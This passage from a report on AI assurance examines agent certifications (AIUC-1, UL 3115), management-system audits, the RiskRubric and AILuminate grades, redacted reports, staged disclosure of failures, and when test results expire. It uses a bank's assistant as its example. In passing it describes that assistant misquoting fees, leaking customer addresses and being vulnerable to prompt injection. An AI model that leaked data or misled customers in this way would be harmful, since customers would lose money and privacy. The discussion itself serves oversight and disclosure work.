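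Sensiba describes a process in which companies fix the vulnerabilities found in testing before the agent is certified. This benefits the agent's users, but it means the certificate doesn't show how many faults the tests found or how serious they were. A buyer who wants to know has to ask for the audit report, which Fin says includes the evaluation results.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises more basic doubts in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to certify, including which tools and data to cover. The bank could truthfully display a certificate for its website assistant even if its phone assistant was untested. The seller also chooses the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules. Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor with no conflicts of interest, and it may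 well be careful, but even an auditor that does not advise its clients may want them to hire it again.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if they certified bad agents. That gives them a good reason to be strict about failures that lead to large claims, but a much weaker one for failures that nobody claims for, such as telling thousands of customers that a €3 withdrawal is free.

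Buyers should also check which part of the work was done by any well-known organization named on the report. The British standards body BSI audits only the operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, so its name on a report does not mean that it tested the agent by attacking it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society.

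The certificate is becoming easier to find. *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in July that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 mark in a registry that buyers already use to check cloud and AI providers. In October, the American accountants' body AICPA launched a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Wider recognition may encourage more companies to have their agents tested, but it does not make existing tests more thorough.

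### UL 3115 and its first certificates

UL 3115, from the safety-testing company UL Solutions, applies to AI-based products in general. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* lists customer-service applications built on language models among the products covered, alongside circuit breakers and heating controls. Assessors examine three areas, each of which includes transparency: technical matters such as robustness, ethical matters such as fairness and data protection, and how the company manages the product over its life.

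In March, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates, for Qcells' energy management system for data centres and Omniconn's smart-building platform. The certificates show that a product can pass, but both products are quite different from the bank's assistant, so they are little help in predicting how strictly UL Solutions would judge an assistant that answers questions about withdrawal fees in Polish.

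The announcement described the certificates as "confirming trustworthy performance in mission-critical environments", but UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) for the AI safety certificate forbid customers to advertise in a way that implies that UL Solutions endorses or guarantees the product. The terms also limit the company's liability to the fees it received. UL Solutions alone decides which requirements apply, and it may write its own if none exist for a product. A buyer should therefore ask for the assessment report, which documents the criteria.

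BSI launched its own assurance schemes in October 2026, including one for the performance of language models (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). Buyers will probably have to compare a growing number of these certificates, and the same questions about scope, failures and dates apply to each.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover instead

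Suppliers often answer questions about an assistant with a document about the company that runs it, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that control an organisation's use of AI. A certificate under this standard does not certify any product, application or output, as UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) for this certification state. Certificates typically last three years, with checks at least once a year.

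An assessment of the management system can still be useful evidence. Earlier interviews suggested that nobody at the bank was responsible for removing old fee schedules, and such an assessment should find gaps like this. But the assistant could misquote today's fee even if the bank had an excellent procedure for removing old schedules.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's security controls worked over a stated period, according to Fini, which sells customer-service AI. The report follows rules set by the AICPA. The auditor might check that employees who left a bank between January and June lost access to its systems. That matters for privacy, but it does not show whether the bank's assistant would give a stranger a customer's address. Zeltser notes that SOC 2's scope does not include the risks specific to AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance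 advises auditors who receive a SOC 2 report to check whether it covered AI-specific risks.

The joint certification from the AICPA and AIUC combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Combining them makes sense because an agent can behave badly even when the company running it is careful, or behave well but store its conversations on a poorly protected server. Buyers will still need to see the two sets of results separately.

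### Letter grades and five-step grades

RiskRubric, a rating from the Cloud Security Alliance, gives each AI model a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F, plus a separate grade in each of six subjects. At launch, testers used more than 1,000 prompts to check each model's reliability and attacked it more than 200 times (Sima, 2025, *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*).

The weights show how much an overall score can conceal. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, lists them before and after a revision:

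| Subject | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% |
| Safety | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% |
| Excessive agency (acting beyond its task) | 0% | 16% |

If the score is a plain weighted average, a model with a zero for privacy and full marks for everything else would score 80 under the old weights and 84 under the new ones. The zero appears on the scorecard, but a bank's customer who sees only the overall grade in an advertisement wouldn't know about it.

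The original RiskRubric also graded only models, so the bank's customers could have learned nothing about the account-lookup tool from a good grade. The revision also grades whole agents and the servers that provide their tools. It adds a confidence index based on how many independent testing programs contributed to a score. The index is a good idea, but three programs can all miss the same problem, and counting them does not show whether they agreed.

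AILuminate is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI. Its safety benchmark uses 12,000 private prompts per language in the official test, covering 12 categories of hazard, and grades a system by how often its answers break the rules:

| Grade | Answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
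| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons explains that the reference combines the results of two fairly small models that anyone can download, chosen because they did best among models of that kind. Every grade below "Excellent" depends on how those two models perform. If an assistant breaks the rules in 1.2% of its answers and the reference does so in 1%, the assistant is graded "Good". If better small models brought the reference down to 0.5%, the same assistant would be graded "Fair" without having changed. Grading this way is reasonable for comparing products on the market, but a parent who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers needs the actual rate, which is 1.2% here.

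The AILuminate benchmark sends single messages, so it cannot detect an assistant whose responses become less safe over a long conversation. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns against relying on the benchmark alone and recommends additional assessments by qualified third parties.

### Full reports and confidential annexes

A full report solves most of these problems for readers who have the time and the right to see it. But few of the bank's customers would read 200 pages, and some of those pages might explain how to attack the assistant. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest different versions for different readers. The company's board, its senior executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a standard summary of the scope, the assurance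 level and the conclusions.

The summary is the weak point, because the company has an incentive to make it flattering and outsiders cannot compare it with the original. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor attest that the summary is fair, and that an arbitrator settle disputes about what to remove. The auditor could also list what the confidential part contains. For example, the statement "The annex describes three attacks that still work" would not help an attacker, but customers would learn from it that three problems remain open.

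### Whether companies should publish failures

Summaries and annexes both raise the question of how much a company should reveal about what went wrong. The argument for publishing failures can be set out in four premises:

1. When an assistant fails, its users and other people bear part of the harm.
2. Some of them can avoid or reduce the harm if they know how it fails.
3. Without publication, they will not find out in time.
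4. Publication prevents more harm than it causes.

When a bank's AI assistant makes a mistake, it can harm the bank's customers. If it quotes the wrong fee, the customer pays the difference unless someone notices. If it reveals an address, it may harm a customer who has never used the assistant.

The second premise holds better for some failures than for others. A customer who knows that the assistant gets about 3% of fee questions wrong can check the fee schedule before making a large withdrawal, but one who knows that it might reveal their address to a stranger can do little except complain or change banks. Publishing the results can still help that customer indirectly, because the bank will want to prevent complaints and departures.

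The third premise can still hold for failures that the bank has already repaired, even though nobody needs to avoid them any more. People whose data leaked before the repair may need to watch for fraud, and Polish callers who thought they were talking to a person may want to know what happened to the recordings of their calls. A history of repairs also helps buyers judge whether a company's testing finds failures.

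Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Critics point out that details of a failure help attackers, which is clearly true of the exact wording of an attack that still works. Fixing one product may not end the danger, because an attack that works on one model can also work on others, as the prompt injection competition showed. If the bank published such an attack after fixing its own assistant, criminals could use it against another bank's assistant.

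Staged disclosure deals with much of this. Cybersecurity researchers already follow a similar practice, and Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to adopt it, with a designated channel for reports and a promise not to retaliate. For the bank, it could work like this:

1. The evaluator immediately gives the bank, and the model supplier if necessary, everything they need to reproduce the failure.
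2. The bank promptly tells customers what kind of failure it is, how serious it is and what they can do, without explaining how to cause it.
3. After the repair, or after a deadline agreed in advance, the evaluator publishes a fuller account. It withholds the exact wording if the attack probably works elsewhere.

The deadline is necessary because the bank could otherwise keep a failure secret by never fixing it. Staging has two drawbacks. A customer who reads only "we found a weakness in how the assistant handles payment references" has to trust the evaluator about how serious it is, and some attackers will be able to work out the rest from the hint. These drawbacks seem acceptable for most failures, and wrong fees, missing AI notices and broken promises about data don't need to be kept secret at all.

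Another objection is that honest companies look worse than secretive ones. Suppose the bank reports 9 leaks in 2,000 answers, while a competitor asks 50 easy questions and reports none. Customers may well choose the competitor, although an assistant with a leak rate of about 6%, more than ten times the bank's, could still show no leaks in 50 questions. The bank would then lose customers because it tested properly, and its managers would probably order a smaller test next year.

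A common format reduces this disadvantage by requiring every company to report the same information, including the number of questions and the risks it did not test. Customers would then see the competitor's "0 of 50" beside the bank's "9 of 2,000". Brundage and colleagues mention an early standard for AI evaluations, AEF-1, that calls for the evaluator's identity, the scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication. But a format cannot make the questions equally hard, and it does not affect companies that publish nothing. Large buyers can put more pressure on those companies by refusing to consider suppliers that leave the form blank, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in their own purchasing.

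The argument therefore justifies publishing what failures exist, how severe and frequent they are, and whether anyone has fixed them, but not every working attack. The objection about appearances is a good reason for companies to publish together, but a poor reason for any of them to hide a severe failure, because the people harmed by that failure gain nothing from the bank's better reputation.

### When a result expires

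Even a complete and honest statement can become misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system, and specify which changes require a new evaluation. The table applies these recommendations to the bank.

| Event | What the bank can no longer rely on | What to do |
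|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Almost every scored result | Repeat the main tests and recalibrate any model grader |
| The bank lets the assistant make payments | The statement that it cannot move money, and any judgement that a successful attack would do little harm | Attack the assistant with the new tool switched on |
| The bank rewrites the instructions | Results on refusals, AI notices and resistance to attack | Repeat those tests, including the harmless requests that resemble attacks |
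| Someone adds a folder to the search index | Results on fees, citations and leaks | Repeat the canary test and a sample of fee questions |
| A customer receives someone else's data | The claim that the leak is fixed | Find the cause, then write new tests based on it |

A repair can make earlier test results out of date. When the bank removed the complaints folder, it changed what the document search could find, which might have affected answers about fees. The model statement therefore says that nobody has repeated the fee test on version 4.3.

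A measured rate can still be correct after an incident. One leak in a million conversations is compatible with "no leaks in 300 requests, so the rate is probably below 1%". But it contradicts "the assistant no longer leaks data", and the bank should withdraw that claim the same day instead of waiting for the next scheduled test.

Some changes should leave earlier results valid, because otherwise an assistant that its developers adjust weekly would never have valid results. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to invalidate a result, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. A practical compromise is to run a small fixed set of questions after every change and the full evaluation after major ones, although the small set reveals only large deteriorations. The bank also needs a contract that requires its supplier to announce model updates, because it may not otherwise notice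 them.

Certification schemes handle change differently. A company with a management-system certificate from UL Solutions must give notice before making any material change that could affect its conformity, including changes to models, data, intended uses or important suppliers. A company with a UL 3115 certificate must report every change to the product, or the certificate becomes invalid. After a report, UL Solutions decides whether to assess the product again. AIUC-1's quarterly tests should eventually catch an unreported fault, but if the bank introduced one the day after a test, its assistant could handle about three million conversations before the next test.

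Customers also need to be told when a result stops applying. A company that loses its UL 3115 certificate must stop using it in advertising, but the service terms don't require the company to tell people who already relied on it. The bank could do better by leaving the old statement on its website, marked with the date and reason it expired. A customer who was charged the wrong fee in February could then check what the bank was claiming at the time.
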